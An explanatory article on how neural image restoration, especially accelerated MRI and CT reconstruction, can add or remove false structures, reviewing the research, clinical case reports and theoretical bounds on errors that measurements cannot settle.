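# Fabricated detail in generative restoration: how to detect it and how to bound it

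## What a restoration system measures and what it fills in

Signal restoration produces a cleaner or more detailed version of a signal from a degraded or incomplete recording. It includes denoising, sharpening, super-resolution (making a large image from a small one) and reconstructing medical images from scanner data. Engineers now do much of this work with neural networks trained on large collections of examples, including generative models like those that make pictures from written prompts. The results are often sharp and convincing, but some of what they show comes from the recording and some from the training, and usually nothing in the picture shows which is which. Software that transcribes speech or summarises documents has a loosely similar problem.

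The standard equation for a recording is y = A(x) + noise, where x is the real object and y is the recorded data. A, the forward model, describes how the object becomes data, including any blur and missing samples. In computed tomography (CT), A turns a slice of the body into X-ray projections taken from a limited number of angles. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A turns the slice into frequency measurements, many of which a fast scan skips. Restoration estimates x from y.

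The recorded data often don't determine a single object. Noise blurs the distinction between similar objects, and A may discard some information entirely. The null space is the set of changes to an object that leave its recorded data exactly the same. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes its contents as "invisible" to the imaging system. The paper also defines a wider, "generalised" null space, which also includes changes that affect the data so weakly that noise makes any estimate of them unstable.

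### Two pixels and one reading

A sensor views an object with only two pixels and records only their average. If it reads 6, the object could be (9, 3), (6, 6), (3, 9) or any other pair of the form (6 + t, 6 − t), and all of these fit the reading equally well. The reading fixes the sum of the pixels at 12 but leaves their difference undetermined. This sensor's null space consists of every change that raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount.

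Real super-resolution works the same way with more pixels. If each pixel of a small image is the average of a 4 × 4 block in the large one, the recording holds one number for every sixteen in the output. *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) builds a restoration method on this split between the measured part of an image and its null-space content. A system can compute the measured part from the recording, in the two-pixel case by copying the average into both places to get (6, 6). It can then add any null-space content and the result will still reproduce the recording, but whether the result looks realistic depends on what the system adds.

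An output has data consistency if passing it back through the forward model reproduces the recording to within the noise. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 either way, then (9, 3) passes, and so does (9, 4), which has an average of 6.5. The output (10, 6) has an average of 8 and fails. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) and *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) both define consistency this way, with the noise level as the tolerance. Passing makes an output a candidate but doesn't show that it is the right one. The realistic candidates form the feasible set, and how far apart they lie varies a great deal from one recording to the next.

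### Where the rest comes from

To choose one output from many candidates, a system needs a prior, which is a set of assumptions, made before it has the input, about which signals are likely. For decades people wrote priors by hand. The usual method is to find the image that minimises a weighted sum of its misfit to the recording and a penalty for being unlikely. If the penalty is the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, the two-pixel answer is (6, 6), because that is the smoothest pair with the right average. A popular alternative, total variation, adds up the sizes of the jumps between neighbours, which favours flat patches with clean edges.

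These assumptions are crude, and they tend to fail in crude-looking ways, softening fine texture or breaking a gradual change into patches. When Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans, total variation oversmoothed fine structures that a trained network recovered faithfully, at least on images like those it had trained on. This result is a good argument for learned priors.

A network can acquire a prior from its training data without anyone writing it down. In the simplest arrangement, engineers show it pairs, each a degraded recording and the clean image it came from, and adjust the network until its outputs are close to the clean images. Suppose that among the training pairs with a reading of 6, 80% came from (9, 3) and 20% from (3, 9). A network that minimises average squared error will output (7.8, 4.2), the weighted mean of the two. It makes the left pixel brighter because the left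 pixel was brighter in most of those training pairs.

A diffusion model needs only the clean images for training. A program adds noise to them, and the network learns to predict that noise. Removing the predicted noise step by step, starting from pure noise, then produces a new image that resembles the training images. For restoration, the software combines steps towards likely images with corrections towards the recording. In the two-pixel case, an ideal diffusion model would return (9, 3) about four times in five and (3, 9) the rest of the time. Each output would look like a real object, unlike (7.8, 4.2), but an object that was really (3, 9) would usually come back reversed, as (9, 3).

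The corrections towards the recording do not repair this. Suppose the current estimate of the two pixels is (10, 6) and the recorded average is 6. The correction lowers both pixels by 2, giving (8, 4), which has the right average but still has a difference of 4. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) reports the same behaviour in a CT method that alternates a correction step with a trained denoiser. The correction never changes the null-space part of the image, so the denoiser alone supplies it, apart from a small effect of clipping pixel values to their legal range. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces false content in diffusion methods to the corresponding step, which moves the estimate towards likely images.

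Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, compared several methods on simulated CT scans of walnuts. With very few X-ray angles, the diffusion methods produced realistic-looking structures that the walnuts did not have, while methods that minimise a misfit plus a penalty tended to blur the uncertain regions. One of the methods that blurred, LSR, uses a learned penalty with about four million parameters, so the difference is not simply between hand-written and learned priors. Denker and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods treat missing data.

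They also retrained the methods on other images and tested them on walnuts again. Models trained on synthetic ellipses returned walnuts made of flat patches, and models trained on photographs of celebrities returned smoother ones. A learned prior can evidently still fail in the crude way older methods did, but its errors are more dangerous when they look convincing.

Abo Oraig inserted an artificial lesion (a small bright blob) into some of a set of tiny test images, then counted lesion-like blobs in the restored versions of the images that had no lesion. A learned prior applied to images unlike its training set produced 0.43 false blobs per image, compared with 0.03 for total variation. The evidence is thin because the study used one small denoiser, and a contrast formula in place of a human reader. In the same study, a prior trained on the right kind of image was more accurate than total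 variation by 2.2 decibels on a standard measure of pixel error, so the mismatch between training and test images is a more likely cause of the false blobs than learning itself.

### What counts as fabrication

A fabrication is meaningful content that the prior added to the output or removed from it, making the output misrepresent the recorded object. Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination", but inconsistently.

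The main disagreement is over whether removing a real structure counts as hallucination. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, reserve "hallucination" for things added and prefer "illusion" when a system replaces a real lesion with normal-looking tissue. A 2025 review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, counts both addition and removal, and *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* includes cases in which abnormal structures turned into seemingly normal ones.

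The broader usage is better for testing a system because the two errors have the same source. The objects (6, 6) and (9, 3) produce the same recording. If the object is (6, 6) and the output is (9, 3), the prior has added an edge, and in the reverse case it has removed one. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, trace both false positives and false negatives to reconstruction methods that ignore the null space. In one demonstration, they gave a network trained to recover pictures of ellipses an image that also contained a bird and a logo. The network completely washed out the unfamiliar detail and distorted a nearby ellipse.

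Several other faults need keeping apart from fabrication:

- Noise is random and depicts nothing.
- Blur is a loss of detail, and usually a visible one. Jin and colleagues exclude it from their definition, along with missing texture and small pixel errors. The border with removal is not sharp, since Bhadra and colleagues do count oversmoothed fine structure in their maps of null-space error. A workable test is whether the output still appears to have detail at that spot. A soft patch warns the viewer that something is missing, and a crisp, empty surface gives no warning.
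- Artifacts are features that come from the imaging or the processing instead of the object. Many are conspicuous, such as streaks. Xia and colleagues treat hallucinations as the subset that looks plausible, whereas Jin and colleagues include conspicuous faults and give them a category of their own.
- Forgery requires someone who means to deceive. Fabrication happens in honest, routine use. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, separate it in a similar way from adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input on purpose to make a network fail.

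Whether a false structure counts as a hallucination depends on its cause as well as its appearance. In one of their simulated scans, Bhadra and colleagues found the same false structure in the output of every method they tried. They did not class it as a hallucination because it came from an error they had introduced into the measurements, not from any method's prior.

### Contradicting the recording, or agreeing with it

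For testing, the most important distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic fabrication. An intrinsic fabrication contradicts the recording, so passing the output back through the forward model gives a result that does not match. An extrinsic fabrication agrees with the recording but is false. If the true object is (3, 9), with its reading of 6, the output (10, 6) is an intrinsic error, which anyone who has the reading and knows how the sensor works can find. The output (9, 3) is an extrinsic error because it reverses the edge but reproduces the reading exactly. Kim and colleagues point out that finding such an error requires the true object or some outside knowledge about it.

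Kim and colleagues deliberately produced both intrinsic and extrinsic fabrications in brain images that they had degraded to imitate a weak scanner, then measured the errors inside the altered patches. Ordinary restorations had a mean squared error of 0.006 against the recording and 0.022 against the true image. With intrinsic fabrications, the errors rose to 0.039 and 0.058. Images with extrinsic fabrications fitted the recording better than ordinary restorations did, with an error of 0.003, but their error against the true image was 0.041, nearly double the ordinary figure.

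Something similar seems to happen without any prompting. Denker and colleagues score data consistency as the squared misfit divided by what noise alone would produce, so values well above 1 indicate a departure from the recording. With 16 X-ray angles, one diffusion method scored 0.63, well within the noise, but was clearly less accurate than LSR. After looking at the images, they attributed the gap to invented structure that fitted the data.

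Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a system's outputs always match the recording to within a noise level ε, any detail it falsely adds or removes can change the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε. This is because the true object's measurements and the output's measurements both lie within ε of the recording, so they lie within 2ε of each other. For example, if the sensor can be off by 0.5, a consistent output can get the average of the two pixels wrong by at most 1, but only the prior limits how wrong it can get their difference.

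The terms intrinsic and extrinsic were already in use for text, with slightly different meanings. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), intrinsic errors in a summary misrepresent material in the source document, and extrinsic errors add material that is not in it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article on the approval of an Ebola vaccine. A summary that says the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error. A summary that adds a line about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article neither supports nor refutes the line. That line may well be true, whereas an extrinsic fabrication in imaging is false by definition.

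Someone looking at a restored image cannot compare it with the true object. They have only the output, perhaps the recording, and perhaps some knowledge of how the recording was made. In practice, they need to judge which parts of the output the recording supports.

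## False structures found in medical scans

The best-documented fabrications come from medical imaging, because researchers can often compare a restored scan with a fuller scan of the same patient. Early studies deliberately induced false structures, but later studies found them in competition entries and then in commercial software running on hospital scanners.

### Tumours added and removed

An MRI scanner can make several kinds of image of the same tissue. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to estimate one common kind of brain image, T1, from another, FLAIR. They used synthetic scans, half of which had tumours, and set the share of tumour images among the T1 training examples at 11 levels from 0% to 100%. They trained a model at each level with each of three methods, then ran all 33 models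 on the same 300 test images.

One of the methods, CycleGAN, learns from unmatched collections of FLAIR and T1 images. It is trained to produce outputs that pass for real T1 images and that a second network can turn back into the originals. When the T1 examples contained no tumours, CycleGAN erased tumours from the scans of patients who had them. When every example contained a tumour, it added tumours to healthy brains. Between these extremes, the share of outputs with an apparent tumour rose with the share in the training examples. The requirement to recover the original didn't prevent this, because a network can hide the information needed to reconstruct it in an image that appears to show something else.

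The FLAIR input showed whether there was a tumour, so missing data can't explain these errors. A strong enough prior can override what the input shows.

Matched pairs of images reduced the problem. A network trained only to minimise pixel-by-pixel error had the least bias, and it failed badly only when it had to translate a tumour after seeing none in training. These results are rough because a small classifier with 80% accuracy judged the images instead of a doctor. The classifier also missed some of the damage, and in some cases it gave the right answer for all 33 outputs even though the tumour visibly shrank or grew as the mix of training images changed. Cohen and colleagues describe their most extreme example as a caricature. They advise doctors not to read such translated images directly.

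Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, showed that very small, deliberately adversarial changes to the input of a reconstruction network could produce false structure in its output. A hospital scanner is unlikely to produce exactly the worst possible disturbance, so the result is better evidence of how badly a network can fail than of how often it will.

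### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition in reconstructing brain scans from incomplete data. The organisers deleted most of the measurements from full scans, gave entrants the remainder and kept the full scans as references. Entrants worked with about a quarter of the measurements in the 4X track and about an eighth in the 8X track. A third track, Transfer, used 4X data from makes of scanner not in the training set. Eight groups submitted 19 entries, which the organisers tested on 894 scans.

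Three finalists in each track were chosen by the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard score that compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images on how well they showed disease, using six cases per track and the full scans for comparison. The radiologists didn't know which team had made which image.

False structures turned up in all three tracks, and all of the published examples came from finalists:

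- At 4X, an entry from the team Neurospin contained a blood vessel that was not in the full scan. Metal surgical staples may have disturbed the signal there.
- At 8X, an entry from the team ATB contained a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. The same image blurred the edges of a tumour-like mass.
- An entry from the team ResoNNance showed a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or an enlarged vessel.

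Some models also replaced an abnormality with what looked like normal anatomy, such as a sulcus or a vessel. This may be the more dangerous error because it removes the sign of disease.

The faulty images had high SSIM scores. A different entry lost about 0.3 in SSIM because its makers had set the air around the head to almost zero, while the reference had noise there. For comparison, the top four entries in the 4X track all scored between 0.955 and 0.965. The difference in the air has no medical importance, but it covers a much larger area than a false vessel does.

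The radiologists' rankings were also a weak safeguard. In 16 of the 18 cases they ranked the image with the highest SSIM first, and a ranking only shows which of the three images is best. They were harsher in their comments, where several said that none of the 8X or Transfer images would be acceptable.

Muckley and colleagues published examples of false structures but no rate, and they knew of no automatic way to count them. Muckley's co-authors include the developers of the finalist entries, some of whom worked for Siemens or for AIRS Medical, the company that won all three tracks. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's praise, but little reason to doubt the faults it shows. Deleting measurements from a finished scan, as the challenge did, also doesn't reproduce every effect of skipping them during the scan. Even so, the results partly answer the objection that adversarial tests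 use unrealistic disturbances. Muckley and colleagues accept that some of those disturbances are unrealistic, but entries in the challenge produced false anatomy from ordinary patient data.

### Deep Resolve on hospital scanners

Deep Resolve Boost is Siemens Healthineers' commercial software for reconstructing images from faster MRI scans. The product page, *Deep Resolve Boost*, advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes "without compromising image resolution".

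*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared accelerated brain scans that used the software with standard ones. According to the main figures, as quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases and as good as or better than the standard in 95.7% of sequences. (A sequence is one run of the scanner with particular settings, and an examination usually includes several.) But new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and existing artifacts became more pronounced in 27.3%. The new artifacts were often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also harder to make out.

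These figures are compatible, because an image can look clean overall and still contain a new fault. But 84.8% is not a fabrication rate, because it may include banding, ringing and other artifacts that a radiologist would recognise and ignore. The quoted figures include no separate count of artifacts that resembled anatomy or disease.

Hakim and colleagues show two patients whose artifacts could pass for disease. The patients' accelerated FLAIR images had less noise than the standard ones but contained new abnormal-looking areas in the temporal lobes, in or just beneath the cortex. The researchers checked the same places on other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, and found no lesions, which is strong evidence that the abnormalities were false. This check works only when the examination includes another sequence that would have shown a real lesion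 and someone thinks to compare them.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes two scans of a 30-year-old man's painful hip at a Swiss hospital, one conventional and one accelerated using Deep Resolve Boost. The conventional images showed a healthy joint, but the accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur. Either finding might have influenced treatment.

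The authors treat the conventional scan as the truth and report no surgical inspection of the joint. The faster scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes 3 seconds. It also used pixels with less than a quarter of the area, which leaves much less signal in each pixel. The case shows that this combination of software and settings can go wrong, but we can't tell how often from a single patient.

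It is also hard to attribute a difference between two separate scans to the network, because the patient may have moved between them and the faster scan collected less data. Isolating the network's contribution would require reconstructing the same accelerated data without it.

In its advice to users, Siemens Healthineers explains why errors at high acceleration may be hard to see. The signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square root of scanning time, to 71% of a full scan's ratio at half the time, 58% at a third and 50% at a quarter. Acceleration lowers it further by adding noise unevenly across the image. GRAPPA, an older method that estimates skipped measurements from their neighbours, leaves this extra noise visible as "noise clouds". Deep Resolve removes the clouds, but detail in those regions may blur. The company also notes that denoising can make known artifacts stand out more, and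 that their position changes with the acceleration factor.

Visible noise in a scan shows a radiologist which part of the image to distrust. Denoising makes that part look reliable even though it is still unreliable.

### Studies that found no loss

Several clinical studies have reached reassuring conclusions. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025) scanned 26 patients both conventionally and with Deep Resolve, producing 113 pairs of sequences from the brain, spine, neck and other areas. The average time per sequence fell from 110.8 to 53.7 seconds. Four readers compared each pair without knowing which scan was which. They used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the faster scan. The average score was 3.56 for overall preference and 3.06 for artifacts. The researchers did not consider the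 difference in artifacts significant.

Lyo and colleagues saw no clear case of the faster scan hiding disease. They did notice new vertical banding in spine images and weaker contrast between grey and white matter in some brain images, but they didn't measure how often artifacts occurred, so their study doesn't contradict the 84.8% figure. Their readers judged which image in each pair had worse artifacts, whereas Hakim and colleagues recorded whether new ones had appeared. Only 28 of the 113 pairs in the Lyo study were of the brain.

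The readers also agreed poorly with one another. Their scores on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.06 to 0.33. The paper presents this as a sign that the two kinds of scan are equivalent, and there may have been little difference in overall look. But an insensitive test would also produce poor agreement.

*Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences* (Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues, 2026) tested a different product, SubtleMR, on 43 patients with knee problems. SubtleMR cut scanning time from 13 minutes 27 seconds to 6 minutes 45 seconds, and two readers found no significant difference in diagnosis. However, they saw more artifacts in one of the four accelerated sequences, possibly because the hospital had sped that one up the most and always ran it last, when patients were more likely to move.

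The readers scored each image as non-diagnostic, equivocal or diagnostic, but the study had no independent evidence of what was wrong with each knee, so a crisp image of a false tear could earn the top score. One author worked for Subtle Medical, which makes the software. The scans date from late 2020 and used version 1.3, so the study is a weak guide to current versions, which could be better or worse.

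An earlier multi-hospital study by Bash, Wang and colleagues had nine authors, including the same employee and four others from Subtle Medical. The researchers found that brain scans taken 60% faster than usual still gave accurate volume measurements after processing. A volume adds up many pixels, so a small false structure would barely affect it.

The largest of these studies concerned stroke. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Altmann and colleagues studied 211 people, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke, and found accelerated and conventional MRI interchangeable on most quality measures. Readers were more confident in their diagnoses with the accelerated images. Greater confidence is useful if the images are right, but a convincing fabrication would also increase it.

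Some studies have examined disease more directly. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, had three readers look for cancer that had spread to the brain in 47 patients. Detection is a much better measure than preference, but both methods they compared used deep learning, so they could have missed a fault common to the two. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, a study of 33 patients in the first 48 hours after brain tumour surgery, examined whether accelerated scans changed how much remaining tumour clinicians perceived.

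### How rare a fault these studies could detect

Suppose the software adds or hides a medically important structure in one patient in 100. A group of 26 patients, the size of Lyo and colleagues' study, would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.99²⁶) of including at least one such case. A study of that size would therefore miss the problem about 77% of the time, even if its readers caught every error in the scans.

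Reversing the calculation gives an upper limit on the rate when a study finds no cases. For n patients, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The table gives exact limits for four of the studies. These are hypothetical, because none of the studies was designed to count fabrications.

| Study | Patients | What readers judged | Highest plausible rate if no patient had a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
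| Lyo and colleagues | 26 | Preference between paired images | 10.9% |
| Husain and colleagues | 43 | Quality, artifacts, whether an image allowed a diagnosis | 6.7% |
| Asari and colleagues | 47 | Image quality and detection of metastases | 6.2% |
| Altmann and colleagues | 211 | Image quality and diagnostic confidence | 1.4% |

Counting the 113 pairs instead of the 26 patients would lower the first figure to 2.6%, but pairs from the same patient are not independent, so the true limit lies between the two figures. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 patients with no cases, and lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000.

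Even these limits hold only if readers notice every fabrication. If they notice half, the limit for 26 patients doubles to about 22%. Hidden disease is even harder to rule out, because only patients who have a disease can have it hidden. The stroke study had 79 such patients, so with no missed strokes the limit would be 3.7%.

These studies are good evidence that accelerated images usually look as good as conventional ones and patients spend much less time in the scanner. Gross failures in a large share of patients would probably have shown up. But the studies were small and judged images mainly on appearance, so they could easily have missed a fabrication that affects one patient in several hundred, a rate that would matter at a hospital that scans thousands of people a year.

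### Where to look for false structures

Most of the false structures in these studies were small, such as a vessel, a groove, a patch of cortex, or a strip of cartilage. An evaluator should therefore compare each output with its reference region by region rather than rely on one score for the whole image. Areas near surgical metal and areas where acceleration amplifies the noise need extra attention. The evaluator can find the areas of amplified noise by reconstructing the same data with an older method and looking for clouds of noise.

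A false structure can look anatomically plausible and show some of the usual signs of a real feature. The false cartilage damage in the Swiss case ran through at least 11 consecutive images, and radiologists often trust a finding more when it continues from one image to the next. Agreement between two systems can also mislead. In one fastMRI case, Neurospin and ATB both inserted false vessels between the same disturbed area and the wall of a nearby fluid-filled cavity. Their networks differed but had learned from the same collection of scans. A separate sequence is a better check because it provides new measurements.

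False structures may also appear when a model is used with unfamiliar scanners or settings. Most fastMRI entrants had trained on Siemens data, and many struggled with scans from GE machines. Much of the trouble arose because GE scanners automatically discard some extra samples that the Siemens and Philips files keep. This difference alone could lower a model's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 unless its developers adjusted for it. ResoNNance's entry produced more artifacts on GE images than on Philips ones.

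Muckley and colleagues measured a fall in quality here but did not count fabrications, so the evidence that false structures become more common is indirect. The fall in quality is consistent with the false blobs in Abo Oraig's small CT experiment. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar disease carries a similar risk, since even their most reliable method failed on tumours when trained only on healthy brains. A hospital should therefore test each combination of scanner, software version and acceleration setting it plans to use, and the test patients should include people with implants, previous surgery and uncommon diseases.

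## Working out which details the data cannot settle

A study of several hundred patients can miss a rare fabrication. But an evaluator can work out part of the risk without running any system, because that part depends only on the forward model, the noise and the range of possible objects. If two quite different objects would produce the same recording, no software can tell them apart from that recording alone.

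### How far apart the candidates lie

A recording's feasible set is the set of realistic objects that fit the recording. The diameter of this set is the distance between its two most distant members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter across all possible recordings ("kernel" is another name for the null space).

Suppose each pixel in the two-pixel example can take any value from 0 to 10, every such pair counts as realistic, and the sensor has no noise. A reading of 6 then fits every pair from (10, 2) to (2, 10), since neither pixel can exceed 10. If distance means the largest difference in any one pixel, the diameter is 8. A reading of 10 fits only (10, 10), so its diameter is 0. A reading of 5 fits both (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are 10 apart. No reading has a larger diameter, so the sensor's kernel size is 10.

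Noise enlarges the feasible set. If the sensor can be off by 0.5, a reading of 6 also fits (10, 1) and (1, 10), and the diameter rises to 9. Knowing more about the object shrinks the set. If (9, 3) and (3, 9) were the only realistic objects, the diameter would be 6, and if (9, 3) were the only one, a system that knew this could restore it perfectly. Nobody has a complete list of realistic brains or landscapes, which causes most of the practical difficulties below.

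### The half-diameter bound

Let x and x′ be two realistic objects that fit the same recording and lie a distance D apart. A system receives the recording and returns an answer z. Going from x to x′ by way of z cannot be shorter than going directly, so

D ≤ |x − z| + |z − x′|.

The two terms on the right are the system's errors when the object is x and when it is x′. They add up to at least D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

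For a noiseless reading of 6, the extremes are (10, 2) and (2, 10), so every answer risks an error of at least 4 on some pixel. The answer (6, 6) achieves this minimum. The answer (10, 2) is exactly right if the object is (10, 2), but wrong by 8 on both pixels if the object is (2, 10). A larger network or more training data can't lower the minimum, because it is the same however the system chooses z.

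*On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that covers non-linear forward models and many ways of measuring distance. The smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve lies between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The upper limit holds because a method can answer with any member of the feasible set. The true object is also in the set, so the error can't exceed the set's diameter. The best single answer is the centre of the feasible set, which is the point whose distance to the furthest candidate is smallest. Earlier mathematicians called the kernel size the "diameter of information".

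The centre can be unrealistic. If the only realistic objects are (9, 3) and (3, 9), the safest answer is their midpoint, (6, 6), which never occurs. A system may therefore have to choose between a blurred output and a realistic one.

A worst case may be too rare to matter, so an average is also useful. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, collect many objects that fit each recording and average the distances between pairs. Half of this average is a lower bound on the average error of any method on those data. They applied this method to locating a single glowing molecule in microscope images, with 25 recordings at each of four levels of image quality and 1,501 candidates per recording. The lower bound was 1.9 nanometres with the best images and 8.2 with the worst. The most accurate of the four estimators they tried had errors of 2.6 and 11.6 nanometres.

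No estimator could narrow that gap. The study measured error as a root mean square, which is minimized by returning the mean of the candidates. The mean's error is always about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times this floor, and the figures match that ratio at all four levels. An engineer could therefore have calculated the best achievable accuracy before building anything.

### When accuracy on one object causes fabrication on another

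Trained systems sometimes reproduce details that their input doesn't determine. Gottschling and colleagues, in *The troublesome kernel*, prove that this success has a cost. They assume three things:

- Adding a certain detail to an object changes its recording by at most a small amount, δ.
- The system reproduces the object with the detail to within δ.
- The system is stable, in the sense that changing the recording changes the output by at most L times as much.

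A recording of the same object without the detail, with noise of up to δ, is within 2δ of the earlier recording, so the restored image changes by at most 2Lδ. It therefore lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the object that has the detail. If δ is 0.1 and L is 5, the restored image of an object without the detail will still show a detail of size 8, accurate to within 1.1.

In one experiment, researchers drew two details on a brain image, a Mickey Mouse and a thumb, and trained a network to reconstruct the edited image from a fifth of the usual MRI measurements. The Mickey Mouse lay in the null space, while the thumb left a clear trace in the data. When they gave the network measurements of the brain without either detail, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

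A fast scan has a large null space. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, and a scan that takes a quarter of the measurements supplies 16,384 numbers, which leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. These changes are dangerous when they combine to turn one realistic image into another. Most combinations would look nothing like anatomy, so the size of the null space alone doesn't show how much fabrication to expect.

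Some methods with hand-written priors avoid the problem. If the assumptions and the measurements are well enough matched, no two very different objects that satisfy the assumptions will produce the same recording. Gottschling and colleagues accept that this holds for methods that assume the image can be described with few non-zero terms. But this protects only objects that meet the assumption, and a real patient may not.

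A system that accurately restores two clearly different objects from nearly identical recordings must be unstable. Suppose the recordings differ by at most η, the objects are D apart, and the system reproduces each object to within η. Then a change of at most η in the recording moves the output by at least D − 2η. With D = 8 and η = 0.1, the system magnifies the change at least 78 times, so a small disturbance in the recording can turn one restored object into the other.

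Gottschling and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, random noise causes fabrications and instabilities with a probability above zero, and that some noise distributions cause them almost every time. They describe these failures as "not rare events", but a probability above zero can still be tiny, and the general theorem doesn't specify how strong the noise has to be.

They also prove that a system with small errors on a given set of images will fabricate details on infinitely many larger collections that include those images. That set can include the test images as well as the training images, so this problem differs from overfitting. The theorem shows only that such collections exist, and the patients at a particular hospital may not form one. Still, the theorem means that a good test score can't prove that a system never fabricates details.

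### What a realistic and consistent system can still get wrong

Iagaru and colleagues consider systems whose outputs are always realistic and consistent with the data. The output of such a system and the true object both belong to the feasible set, so a detail that the system falsely adds or removes can be no larger than the set's diameter. Across all recordings, it can be no larger than the kernel size. If a realistic output is wrong by more than the diameter, it must be inconsistent with the recording.

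They also prove a lower bound. If the system gives one answer per recording, or a tight cluster of answers, that answer will be wrong by about half the diameter or more for at least one object in the feasible set. This is the half-diameter bound again, except that the output is realistic, so the error appears as believable detail. The researchers call such fabrication "inevitable", but the theorem doesn't show how often it happens, because the object for which the answer is wrong could be common or extremely rare.

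A system can avoid this result by returning a wide spread of answers, such as both (9, 3) and (3, 9), or by giving up realism and returning a blur.

Adding noise to the training recordings is a common way to make a network less sensitive to small disturbances. Gottschling and colleagues compared three networks trained on the same images, using about 17% of the MRI measurements. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with heavy noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

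This treatment addresses instability, but it can't separate objects that share a recording. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a system will fabricate if it gives nearly the same realistic answer to every recording within the noise level. For example, a system that returns (9, 3) for every reading near 6 is stable but wrong every time the object is (3, 9). Training with noise may still reduce fabrication indirectly, by making a network so much less accurate that its output no longer clearly shows either object.

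### Searching for different objects with the same recording

To use the half-diameter bound, an evaluator needs two distant objects that fit the same recording. Iagaru and colleagues propose searching for them in a data set:

1. Collect realistic images and use the forward model to calculate the recording that each would produce.
2. Take a new recording and keep every image whose calculated recording matches it to within the noise.
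3. If nothing matches, stop without drawing a conclusion.
4. Measure the distance between every pair of matching images, and find the two that are furthest apart.
5. Halve that distance. Every system risks an error at least this large on this recording.

Someone who knows the subject should then look at the two images, because a large numerical distance may have no practical importance. A score for the whole image can also hide a small false structure, as in the fastMRI challenge, so Iagaru and colleagues measure distance only within a region of interest.

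They first tested the theory on a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12, then trained the same kind of network to restore them at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. For comparison, the most similar shrunken images were about 0.2 to 0.4 apart. The training images included no 1s, 3s or 4s, but they counted these digits as realistic when calculating the kernel size.

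Without noise, no two digits in the collection had identical shrunken versions, so the calculated kernel size was zero. The network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits that were not in its training data. With noise of 0.3, the kernel size rose and some outputs contained fabrications. With noise of 0.6, the fabrications were more common and more serious, and in one case the network restored a 4 as a 9. The outputs of both networks trained with noise were consistent with their recordings, so checking data consistency would not have detected the false digits.

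The researchers then treated some of the false digits as if they were real. They calculated the recording each would have produced, added 50 different samples of noise, and ran the network again. It restored the false digits correctly. The network restored the 9 reliably but got the 4 wrong because the two digits' recordings were too similar to separate, as the theory predicts.

This is a small experiment with one network for each noise level. Fabrications were counted by eye, and some were ambiguous. Noise would make the task harder under any theory. The kernel size is also zero partly because the collection is limited, since someone could presumably write a 4 and a 9 that become identical when shrunk.

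A more practical test involved sharpening images from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation satellite, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres. The data set had only 179 pairs of images, far too few to contain two whole scenes with the same recording. So Iagaru and colleagues cut the scenes into more than 160,000 patches, each measuring 16 × 16 pixels in the sharp version and 4 × 4 in the satellite's version. Many of these patches had matches.

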